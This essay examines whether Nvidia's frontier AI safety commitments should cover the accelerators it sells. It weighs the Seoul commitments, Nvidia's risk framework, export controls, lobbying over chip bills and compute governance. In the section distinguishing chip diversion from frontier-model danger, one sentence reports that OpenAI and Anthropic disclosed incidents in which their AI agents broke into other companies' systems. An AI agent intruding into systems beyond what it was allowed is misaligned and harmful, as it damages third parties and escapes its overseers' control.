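# Whether a chipmaker's safety commitments should cover the compute it sells

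## What Nvidia's safety framework covers, and what it leaves out

Nvidia is an American company that designs accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Its main accelerators are data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip it first sold for video games), which most large AI laboratories buy or rent. Nvidia also builds AI models. In 2025 it published a safety framework for those models, a document that sets out which severe risks a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework contains no commitment about the accelerators.

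People disagree about whether the boundary belongs there. Nvidia holds that governments decide who may buy its chips and that its job is to obey them. Some critics think a company that supplies the means of building a dangerous system takes on part of the responsibility for it. Others would give that responsibility to the cloud companies that rent out the chips, the developers who train on them, or governments. Much of the argument is practical, including whether a seller can find out where its chips have gone.

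### From the chip designer to the laboratory

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms, chiefly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, to make them. Server makers then build the chips into complete machines. Nvidia names Cisco, Dell Technologies, HPE and Supermicro among the companies that put its GPUs and software into their systems. The machines go to data centre operators, which may be large cloud companies such as Microsoft or Amazon, neoclouds such as CoreWeave (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators), or AI developers with their own sites. Many AI laboratories rent their chips from a company that bought them from another company, so Nvidia may have no sales contract with the people who train a model on its hardware.

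Nvidia's relationship with the biggest laboratories, though, is much closer than the chain suggests. NEI Magazine's *OpenAI taps Nvidia for AI power* described a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems to train and run its next models. Nvidia meant to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into use, and the two companies planned to coordinate their hardware and software development. These totals deserve some caution because a letter of intent is only a plan. But Nvidia has since put its own money at risk for its customers. In August 2026 it gave financial backing to an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, according to The Star's *Nvidia backs OpenAI in massive Ohio AI hub* (2026), a Bloomberg report. It had earlier provided a financial backstop for CoreWeave, and has invested directly in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

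Laboratories need so many chips because of the amount of arithmetic in training. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts all of them a little at a time as the model works through an enormous body of text and other data. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

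Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. The parameter and token counts are illustrative, since laboratories rarely publish the real ones. Nvidia's H100, its main data-centre accelerator of 2023, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would need roughly 3,200 years. To finish in 100 days, a laboratory would need about 11,600 chips running at full speed. Because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, a more realistic speed is 40% of the peak, which raises the number to about 29,000.

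Memory is another reason a laboratory needs many chips. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so even one copy of the model has to be spread over 25 or more chips. Those chips must exchange results constantly, so laboratories train on clusters with very fast links between machines. Laboratories also need chips for experiments and for serving users once the model is ready. Ten gigawatts would power several million accelerators at about two kilowatts each, including cooling and networking.

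### What the Seoul signatories promised

Nvidia's framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them. One commitment was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. MLex (2025) reported Nvidia's signature on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, and described the company as "principally a hardware developer". An undated list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, named Nvidia, Mistral AI and five others as signatories that had not published a framework. Nvidia published its framework in August.

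*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy from AGORA, gives the full text of the promises, and the wording makes their scope clear. Signatories promise to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly. Eight numbered paragraphs follow. In the first five, each company promises to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, say what it will do if it cannot, and keep improving these practices. The strongest promise, in the fourth paragraph, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case. The last three paragraphs cover internal accountability and openness towards governments and the public.

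None of the numbered paragraphs covers compute that a signatory supplies to others, and neither does the list of good practices before them. That list includes red-teaming (paying people to attack a model to find its weaknesses) and protecting unreleased model weights, the files that hold a trained model's parameters. The first paragraph comes closest, because companies agree there to consider foreseeable use and misuse, but only of their own models. A closing definition also limits every mention of models or systems to frontier ones.

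This omission was probably deliberate. The original sixteen signatories included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to other AI developers, and Samsung, which makes chips. The two governments likely wanted each developer to answer for what it builds and releases, and wrote the text for that. As a result, the commitments cover only a small part of what a company like Nvidia does.

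### The Frontier AI Risk Assessment

Nvidia's framework is *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four of its employees describing a process that applies from August 2025. They state at the outset that Nvidia has no frontier models under development. They say Nvidia already uses the process for its other AI models and could apply it to any future frontier model.

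Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model more narrowly than the Seoul text does, which makes an Nvidia model less likely to count as one. The Seoul text covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while their definition requires a model to exceed the capabilities of every model in existence. An Nvidia model that matched the best from OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore meet the Seoul definition but not Nvidia's. Taken literally, the narrower definition stops applying to a record-breaking model as soon as that model exists, because no model can exceed itself. This is probably loose drafting, and it matters less than it might because the ordinary process still applies to models below the frontier.

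Simkin and colleagues then list the kinds of AI-based product that Nvidia mainly provides:

- AI model files, meaning the software code and learned parameters of a model;
- containers, which bundle a model with the other software it needs to run;
- web-based inference APIs, through which a user sends data to a model on a remote server and gets an answer back;
- AI systems inside larger products such as robots and automated vehicles.

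GPUs are not on the list. An accelerator is not obviously an "AI-based product", and the word "mainly" shows that the list was not meant to be complete. Still, the rest of the process applies to these four types.

That process begins with a preliminary assessment during the design phase. Staff give the product a model risk score from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria: what it is for, what it can do, and how far it acts on its own. The highest of the three becomes the overall score, which determines who must approve the work. At 1 or 2, the engineering team documents its evaluation results. At 3, it also documents its risk mitigations and periodically reviews them. A 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and the consent of the head of the business unit. At 5, an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, must approve the detailed assessment.

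Suppose a neocloud orders 50,000 accelerators, which it plans to rent to a lab for training a new general-purpose model. The table applies the three criteria to the order, and then to the model as if Nvidia were training it.

| Criterion | Examples from the scale | The chip order | The model, if Nvidia trained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use case | Retail, or no intended industry (1); healthcare (3); defence and security (4) | No real match; "no intended industry" at a stretch | 1, for no intended industry |
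| Capabilities | Object detection (1); text generation (2); a wide variety of undefined capabilities (5) | No match | 5 |
| Level of autonomy | Inference API (1); autonomous agent without user approval (5) | No match | 1 to 5, depending on how Nvidia released it |

An order for 50,000 accelerators gets no score. Two of the criteria have no entry that a chip could meet, because every entry describes something a model does. The use-case criterion happens to fit, since the order could be listed as having "no intended industry", but that would put it in the lowest category, alongside software that recommends films. That category requires documenting evaluation results, which a chip order doesn't have. The sensible reading is that the scoring criteria do not apply to chip orders.

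If Nvidia used the same chips to train the same model itself, the score would be 5, and the project would need a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. The model would pose much the same danger to the public whether Nvidia or a customer trained it.

Simkin and colleagues consider compute as a measure of risk and reject it. They argue that their three criteria are a better proxy than compute thresholds, which are rules that take effect once the training of a model uses more than a set number of operations. This is a reasonable view for rating a model. An object detector that counts stock in a shop may take as much compute to train as one that looks for surgical instruments in a hospital, but a mistake by the hospital's detector could hurt somebody. For a chip order, however, the amount of compute is the only property that bears on what the customer could build,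 so without that measure the assessment has no way to take the order into account.

The boundary is also a little odd because Nvidia accepts duties for what customers do with its models. The controls that Simkin and colleagues propose for frontier models include know-your-customer checks, which are inquiries into who a buyer is and what the purchase is for, on API users "with high output needs". They also propose caps on the number of requests, classifiers that detect and block misuse, and licence terms that forbid certain applications. In the worst case, Nvidia could withdraw a model. Simkin and colleagues mention no know-your-customer check for a company that buys accelerators, however many it buys.

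Difficulty of control cannot by itself explain why Nvidia's process includes downloadable models but leaves out the accelerators it sells. Nvidia can see and refuse API requests that pass through its servers, whereas a chip it has sold runs in somebody else's building. But a downloaded model is in a similar position, and Simkin and colleagues write that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once users can download a model. They keep such models inside the process and weigh the hazards with the form of release in mind. A better explanation for leaving out accelerators is that Nvidia made the model and did not make whatever the customer trains.

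GPUs appear near the end of the paper as equipment. Simkin and colleagues point out that fast computing makes thorough stress-testing of frontier models feasible, and they recommend a GPU-accelerated Nvidia tool for cleaning training data. The closing pages on governance describe risk teams that can intervene in model development timelines, product launches and strategic planning. This passage is about the risks of frontier models, so Nvidia is unlikely to read "product launches" as including new accelerators, though the phrase could be read that way. The authors promise to review and update the framework regularly, so its scope could change.

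Other companies' frameworks also focus on their own models, including those of firms that rent out compute. Nvidia's is one of the looser ones in how it covers those models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. Nvidia's was one of the three without any, although METR counted it among the eight with conditions for halting development.

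### What Huang signed at the White House

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The other signatories were President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Huang was the only signatory whose main business is selling chips. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

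The accord's specific undertakings are about models. Each company agrees to set up internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of "their models" (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend), and an internal team to check that those controls work. It also agrees to bring in an independent outside auditor and to have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. None of these four layers involves the sale of chips, and customers appear in the text as people whom the controls should reassure. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* also quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Taken alone, that line could cover accelerators, since Nvidia's own technology is mostly chips, but it is about developing technology rather than selling it.

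The follow-up to the accord has also focused on models. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories, including Nvidia, and the White House announced deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* noted that the consequences of missing a deadline are unknown. Nvidia's auditor will therefore examine Nvidia's own models, though the company said in 2025 that it was developing no frontier models. The auditor will have no mandate to examine the accelerators on which other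 signatories train their models.

A day after that meeting, the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that runs discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI that grew out of a summit with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. Accounts of Nvidia's role differ. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, lists the company as a signatory, while Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports only that Nvidia people worked on the text. The difference matters little for compute, because the principles, as Constantin summarises them, are broad values, such as that power over AI should not go unaccountable, and none of them deals with selling chips.

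### Two meanings of "covering compute"

Extending Nvidia's safety commitments to the compute it sells could mean making Nvidia control where its chips go and who uses them. The concern would then be diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. Governments already regulate this through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs in the United States. When President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older accelerator, to approved customers in China, the Commerce Department was to vet the buyers, and the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits, Communicate reported. A commitment by Nvidia on diversion would add to such rules or help enforce them. It might consist of stricter checks on buyers or of location verification, which is any method of confirming where a chip is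 after its sale.

The same person may instead mean that Nvidia should care how safely its lawful customers train. The worry is that a customer will train a dangerous model without proper tests, fail to protect the weights, or carry on when it should stop. A commitment to address this might be a term in the sales contract that requires the customer to publish and follow a safety framework, or a refusal to supply a laboratory that had dropped its precautions.

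Chip diversion and danger from frontier models can each occur without the other. According to the Hindustan Times report on the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Both are American firms in which Nvidia has invested. A perfect record of every accelerator's location would have shown their chips where they were supposed to be, and would not have prevented the break-ins. Conversely, a university under export restrictions might use a few smuggled GPUs to forecast the weather, which would be illegal diversion but would add nothing to the danger from frontier models.

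Evidence about chip diversion therefore has little bearing on concerns about careless lawful customers, and vice versa. Proof that smugglers move large numbers of chips would be a good reason to track chips, but a poor reason for Nvidia to ask OpenAI about its test results. Nvidia's answer that it obeys export controls may be a good response to concerns about diversion, but it leaves open whether the company owes the public anything when a lawful customer is careless.

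Checks on where chips are and checks on what they compute are easy to confuse because some of the tools overlap. A seller running a know-your-customer check can ask a buyer where it will install the chips and what it will train on them. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip or its firmware that monitors or limits its use, could in principle report a location or the size of a training run. Nvidia's public objection to kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, applies whatever the switch is for. The two kinds of check demand very different things of a customer, however. A cloud company might be willing to confirm that its accelerators are still in Texas but refuse to tell the manufacturer what its tenants are computing.

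## Nvidia's case: governments set the limits and the seller obeys them

Nvidia leaves chip sales out of its safety commitments mainly because it thinks governments should set the limits on them. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on how restricted accelerators reach China. He said that whatever the outcome of the senators' policy debates, "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). On this view, a safety framework need not mention accelerators, because the law already contains every duty that comes with selling them.

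### Why a seller might leave the limits to others

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, based his argument on the nature of the product when he testified about AI rules to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington’s Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, the company's own account of the day, reports Dally's explanation that Nvidia invented the GPU in 1999 for graphics and adapted it in 2006 for other kinds of parallel processing. Scientists in many fields began using it, and some found that it suited neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. Dally's written examples of people who now use AI at work came from business, healthcare and climate science. The same accelerator can train a chatbot, forecast a storm or read a hospital scan, and nothing about it when it leaves the factory shows which of these it will be used for.

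Finkle then says developers are responsible for what a model does, because they set its limits when they train it and define its outputs. Dally mentioned NeMo Guardrails, free Nvidia software that helps developers keep a model's answers accurate and appropriate. He also suggested that regulators had a natural role in making sure exceptionally large new models are safe. On this view, the chipmaker's job is to supply good hardware and perhaps some helpful software. On the day of the testimony, Nvidia also joined the Biden White House's voluntary commitments on testing and protecting AI models, so the boundary in its 2025 framework is not new.

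Nvidia's case is strongest on who should decide which buyers get its chips. Townhall's *Jensen Huang Faced Four Hours of Questions* (2026), an opinionated report on a conservative news site, argues that elected officials and the agencies accountable to them, not chief executives, should make national security decisions. This is a good argument, because a government has intelligence that a vendor never sees, and voters can remove a president but not Nvidia's board. Nvidia's size strengthens the argument, especially for people who distrust the company. Fortune (2025) put its share of the GPU market at over 80%, and a private blacklist kept by a company that large could shut a country's universities out of AI without a hearing or an appeal.

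The last step in Nvidia's argument is that a company that obeys the law has done its part. Huang described a global team that evaluates potential sales, carries out due diligence and looks for red flags, and he listed two new senior posts and a new board committee for this work. Townhall adds that critics blame Huang both for allegedly breaking export law and for failing to foresee risks the law did not address, and it seems unfair to hold a company to a rule that nobody had written.

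### Where the argument strains

Supporters of tighter controls reject the idea that AI chips are ordinary goods. In a comment published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called them "strategic technologies with national security implications". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling them to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Amodei's comparison fails on the point Nvidia cares about, because AI chips have civilian uses, such as in hospitals, and nuclear weapons do not.

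The claim that chips are general-purpose is true of a single GPU but much less true of a large order. A large training run needs tens of thousands of accelerators, and the few buyers who order that many are mostly cloud companies and AI developers, not hospitals or game studios. The variety of uses for one GPU is a good reason not to question everyone who buys one, but it is a much weaker reason not to question a buyer who orders 50,000.

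Nvidia's claim to have done its part also depends on whether it complied, and several lawmakers doubt that it did. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that after Nvidia's general counsel testified to two House committees on 2 December, Representative Brian Mast, a Republican who chairs one of them, said the company had probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker. Huang says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

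Obeying the law works as a safeguard only if the government acts when it should. Townhall reported that the Treasury Department recommended in May 2026, in a classified memo, that the government blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. The Commerce Department did so only in late November. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said after the hearing that he had more questions for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, than for Huang. The delay helps Nvidia's case, because officials had the information and the power to act. It also shows a weakness in relying on the law alone, since for about six months no listing required Nvidia to refuse Megaspeed, although part of the government already thought it should.

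The gap is wider for the other worry, that a lawful customer will train a dangerous model carelessly. Dally pointed to regulators in 2023. Three years later, a House proposal for a federal minimum standard of safeguards on powerful models was still a draft, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. On this risk, Nvidia is deferring to limits that the federal government has not yet set.

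### The AI Diffusion rule

Nvidia has also worked to keep some limits from becoming law. The largest was the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. According to IT-Online, the rule required a licence to send advanced computing chips, or the weights of the most advanced AI models, to a long list of destinations. Its purpose was to stop China from obtaining the technology through third countries. Fortune noted that the restrictions covered close US partners, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

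In a public statement under Ned Finkle's name, Nvidia criticized both the rule and the way officials had made it. Finkle wrote that the federal government had until then "wisely refrained from dictating the design, marketing and sale of mainstream computers". He argued that the rule would control technology already in gaming PCs and do nothing for American security. He also objected that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and "without proper legislative review".

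The general-purpose argument in that statement relies on the word "mainstream", but the licence requirement was for advanced chips and the weights of leading models, which few people would call mainstream. The procedural complaint is stronger because an outgoing administration had written a rule for most of the world's trade in AI hardware, and a company that wants elected officials to set the limits may reasonably want a legislature involved.

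Nvidia, alongside Microsoft and Oracle, lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before it came out, according to a second report by Fortune (2025). After the election, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and moved to rescind it, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's Townhall opinion piece against new chip limits.

### The GAIN AI Act

The next proposed limit came from Congress. The GAIN AI Act, which Banks championed, would have required makers of advanced AI chips to give American customers priority before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it on 9 October 2025 as part of a larger package. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called this "a setback for the industry's efforts to block the measure". Technology leaders and industry groups had argued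 that the bill would restrict competition and weaken innovation.

Congress then dropped the measure from the final National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill that members like to attach other laws to because it passes every year. Khawam attributes the removal to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December 2026 that Nvidia had led the effort with White House backing.

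Some of the idea survived in the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on sales of the H200 to China. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries a press release from Banks, claims that the rule includes the core principles of his bill. Khawam explains that officials now consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. An exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it sells in the United States, and must attest that its Chinese customers run their own know-your-customer checks. Khawam estimates that China could still acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips under the cap, about twice what its own factories were likely to make in 2026. The rule therefore protects American supply by limiting the total sent to China, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority.

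### What Nvidia says now, and what Banks asked

Nvidia's public position had changed greatly by the end of 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scandal fed a bipartisan push for stricter export controls.

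On 30 November, in a press release about its compliance programmes, Nvidia said it had "always supported first and best access" to leading American chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. It also said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. In his Senate statement, Huang similarly promised that America would get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country.

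Banks had spent the previous year trying to pass a law close to that. By Eastland's account, he complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and asked whether Huang now supported it. He reminded Huang of calling the bill "detrimental" to the United States, a comment Huang had made to reporters at the Capitol in late 2025. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment and did not know the details of the bill. Banks told CNN afterwards that he saw "inconsistencies" in Huang's testimony (Parks 2026, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*).

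Banks's $5 million is probably too high for lobbying on one bill. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $4.9 million as Nvidia's entire federal lobbying budget for 2025, seven times what it spent in 2024. Quiver Quantitative quotes a filing for the last quarter of 2025 that lists the defence bill, the Chip Security Act (a bill on tracking chips) and export regulations, but also quantum computing, energy and workforce development. If Banks was using the annual total, only part of it was spent on opposing him.

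Nvidia may have served American customers first all along and objected only to a law that would make it prove this to officials, which would reconcile its two positions. But "first and best" would then describe a practice that Nvidia could drop at any time, which is much less than Banks wanted. Nvidia's new confidence in Congress also looks less meaningful because both parties were by then preparing to pass limits whether or not Nvidia approved.

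AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, saying that Huang's actions showed "why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress must legislate. She and Nvidia agree that Congress should set the limits, but they disagree about whether Nvidia would accept strict ones.

### Does lobbying undercut the claim?

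If the law defines a seller's whole duty, a seller that helps write the law helps define its own duty. Nvidia's answer is Huang's statement that it will comply whatever the policy outcome. The company argues for its view while the question is open, as any citizen may, and obeys once the government has decided.

The ordinary defence of corporate lobbying supports him. The American constitution protects the right to petition the government, and legislators need to hear from people who design chips. Nvidia's opponents lobby too. Issue One found that Nvidia spent $1.25 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic spent $1.97 million and Meta nearly $6 million. Export controls were among Anthropic's main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in those controls, since it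 competes with Chinese developers who would benefit from American chips. Congress hears from both sides and makes the decision.

These points are a fair defence of lobbying, but they give less support to the view that compliance is enough. That view treats the law as an outside judgement on what Nvidia may sell, and Nvidia cannot cite the law as independent proof that it owes nothing more after campaigning to make it lenient. The GAIN AI Act is the clearest example. If it had become law, Huang's own principle would have obliged Nvidia to put American buyers first. Congress removed that duty at least partly because Nvidia asked it to, so obeying the law now requires less of Nvidia than it otherwise would have.

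This weakens Nvidia's case only to the extent that its lobbying mattered, which is hard to measure. The White House also wanted the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill, and might have got its way without help. Nvidia's lobbying budget was also modest for the industry, where Meta spent $26 million in 2025. But Nvidia had a lot of sales to protect. Eastland reports that it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region that includes China in the three months to October 2026. At that rate, its entire lobbying budget for 2025 would equal about four and a half hours of sales there.

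The defence from expertise holds only if the company gives lawmakers good information. Nvidia could tell from its own order book, better than anyone in Congress, whether exports to China would leave American buyers waiting. Huang need not know every bill that concerns his company, but he had publicly condemned this one while Nvidia led the campaign against it. His statement a year later that he did not know its details fits badly with the idea of an expert informing the legislature.

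Some opposition to chip limits has come from people whose backers nobody has identified. According to Khawam, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to limit chip sales to China, within two days in January 2026, using strikingly similar wording and, in two posts, the same typo. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions". No one has published evidence that Nvidia paid for the posts, so the episode should not count against the company unless someone does.

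### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House on 18 December 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. Huang publicly opposed it. Banks and Warren backed a Senate version, which Banks got into the Senate's defence bill in July. Both versions would ban sales of the best chips to "countries of concern", which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and make the next tier harder to sell to them. FDD Action (2026), which supports the Senate bill, and Banks's press release describe that bill's terms, and Khawam describes the House committee's text.

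| | House committee version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Commerce must refuse every licence | Ban continues for 18 months |
| H200-class chips | Commerce must tell Congress 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress can vote to block it | Commerce must tell Congress 30 days ahead, and certify that exports will not undermine American supply or break end-use controls |
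| Blanket approvals | Existing licences end, and new ones wait for a national AI strategy | Not allowed |

The certification about American supply reflects the same concern as the GAIN AI Act, but Commerce would now have to make that certification. This fits Nvidia's principle fairly well, because officials would make the judgement and the seller would wait for it.

The congressional veto in the House version is weaker than it sounds. Mast's committee copied it from the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block a sale since the 1970s. None has succeeded, because a president can veto the resolution. Khawam values the notice because it brings a sale into public view, but he calls the formal 30-day period a backstop. He writes that the more important work under the arms-sales law happens earlier, when officials tell the committees about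 a planned sale in confidence and settle objections.

The House text also has a rule against designing around the limits. Commerce would have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met even the lower thresholds, so Nvidia could not export a new chip designed to fall just under the higher one. The rule bears on what "comply fully" means, because Nvidia designed the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, to fall below the export thresholds then in force. A defender would say that Nvidia obeyed the limits the government set. Critics would answer that the thresholds were there to keep powerful chips from China, and that Nvidia used them as a design target.

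The bill's chances improved sharply in early December. In late November the House's version of the defence bill contained nothing comparable. House and Senate leaders then agreed to attach the Overwatch Act to the final text, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, gave the final approval needed on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little. The Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months and try to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

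Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so for those chips the Act would mostly turn his policy into law. The conditions on the H200 would hurt Nvidia's sales more, although the company says it has already stopped selling that chip under licence. Opponents warn that limits like these will send foreign buyers to rivals such as Huawei. The Act's sale limits would not apply to an American laboratory buying accelerators at home, however carelessly it trained its models, so Nvidia could comply fully without asking that buyer anything about safety.

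## The case that supplying the compute carries responsibility

Nvidia could obey every export rule and still sell 50,000 accelerators to an American laboratory that trains a dangerous model on them and barely tests it. The argument that Nvidia would then bear some responsibility has five steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, which is scarce.
2. Only a few companies supply that compute.
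3. Those companies can foresee that some frontier models could do severe harm.
4. They have some power to make the harm less likely.
5. They therefore owe some care over whom they supply, and on what terms.

Under this argument, the seller is not answerable for everything the buyer does, and in some cases it could meet its responsibility by asking the buyer a few questions.

### Scarce chips and few sellers

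Much of the evidence on scarcity and supply comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 19 researchers, some of them at OpenAI. It is about how governments and other authorities could use compute to govern AI. Whether a chipmaker owes the public anything beyond what governments require is a separate question.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" singles out four properties of compute. It is detectable, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre with a very large power supply. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and look up how fast they are. Its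 supply is also concentrated. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Sastry and colleagues then rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
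| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data and algorithms are harder to regulate than compute, largely because people can copy them. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict an encryption method called RSA. Trained models are also hard to control, since somebody who downloads or steals one can run it on a fairly small amount of hardware that regulators would struggle to find. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI would not be enough against the most severe risks, and that authorities also need some control over development. For a chipmaker, the useful time to act is therefore before training starts, while the laboratory is still buying its chips.

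The ability to exclude users supports the argument against Nvidia less than it seems to. Nvidia can withhold a chip only before it ships. After that, the buyer decides who uses it. Because a cloud company keeps its chips, it can cut off a tenant halfway through a training run.

Developments since 2024 have also weakened the claims about scarcity and concentration. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That figure covers only the final run, not earlier experiments, but Sastry and colleagues had written that advanced models typically take tens of thousands of chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's, so a refusal by Nvidia to sell would hurt some laboratories much more than others.

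Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers increasingly improve results by using more compute to run a model, which weakens rules that count only the compute used in training. This is a bigger problem for regulators than for a chipmaker, whose customers need accelerators for both training and running models.

The argument is also limited, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledged from the start, because some narrow models, such as those that work only on biology, could be dangerous while needing little compute. An order small enough to train one would look like thousands of others. So the case for a chipmaker's duty covers the largest general-purpose models at most. Those still seem to need a lot of compute, given that OpenAI plans to install ten gigawatts of it.

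### What a chipmaker can foresee and do

If frontier models caused severe harm, Nvidia could hardly say it was surprised. Simkin and colleagues list hazards that these models may present, including finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, helping people develop weapons of mass destruction, and manipulating the public with AI-made content. They were writing about models that Nvidia might build, but the hazards do not depend on who trains the model.

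However, this knowledge is about a type of product, and Nvidia may have no idea which customer's model will do harm, or when. Such general knowledge seems enough to justify a precaution like asking every very large buyer the same questions, but it is a poor reason to refuse a particular buyer who has done nothing unusual.

Nvidia also has some power over its buyers, at least while its chips are in short supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relies on a Bloomberg report with unnamed sources, cloud companies in the region must now join Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring system for chips in customers' data centres, to become official partners. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to chips. Nvidia uses these benefits to learn where its chips are, and could in principle attach other conditions to them. It is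 less clear how much it could demand of a laboratory as large as OpenAI.

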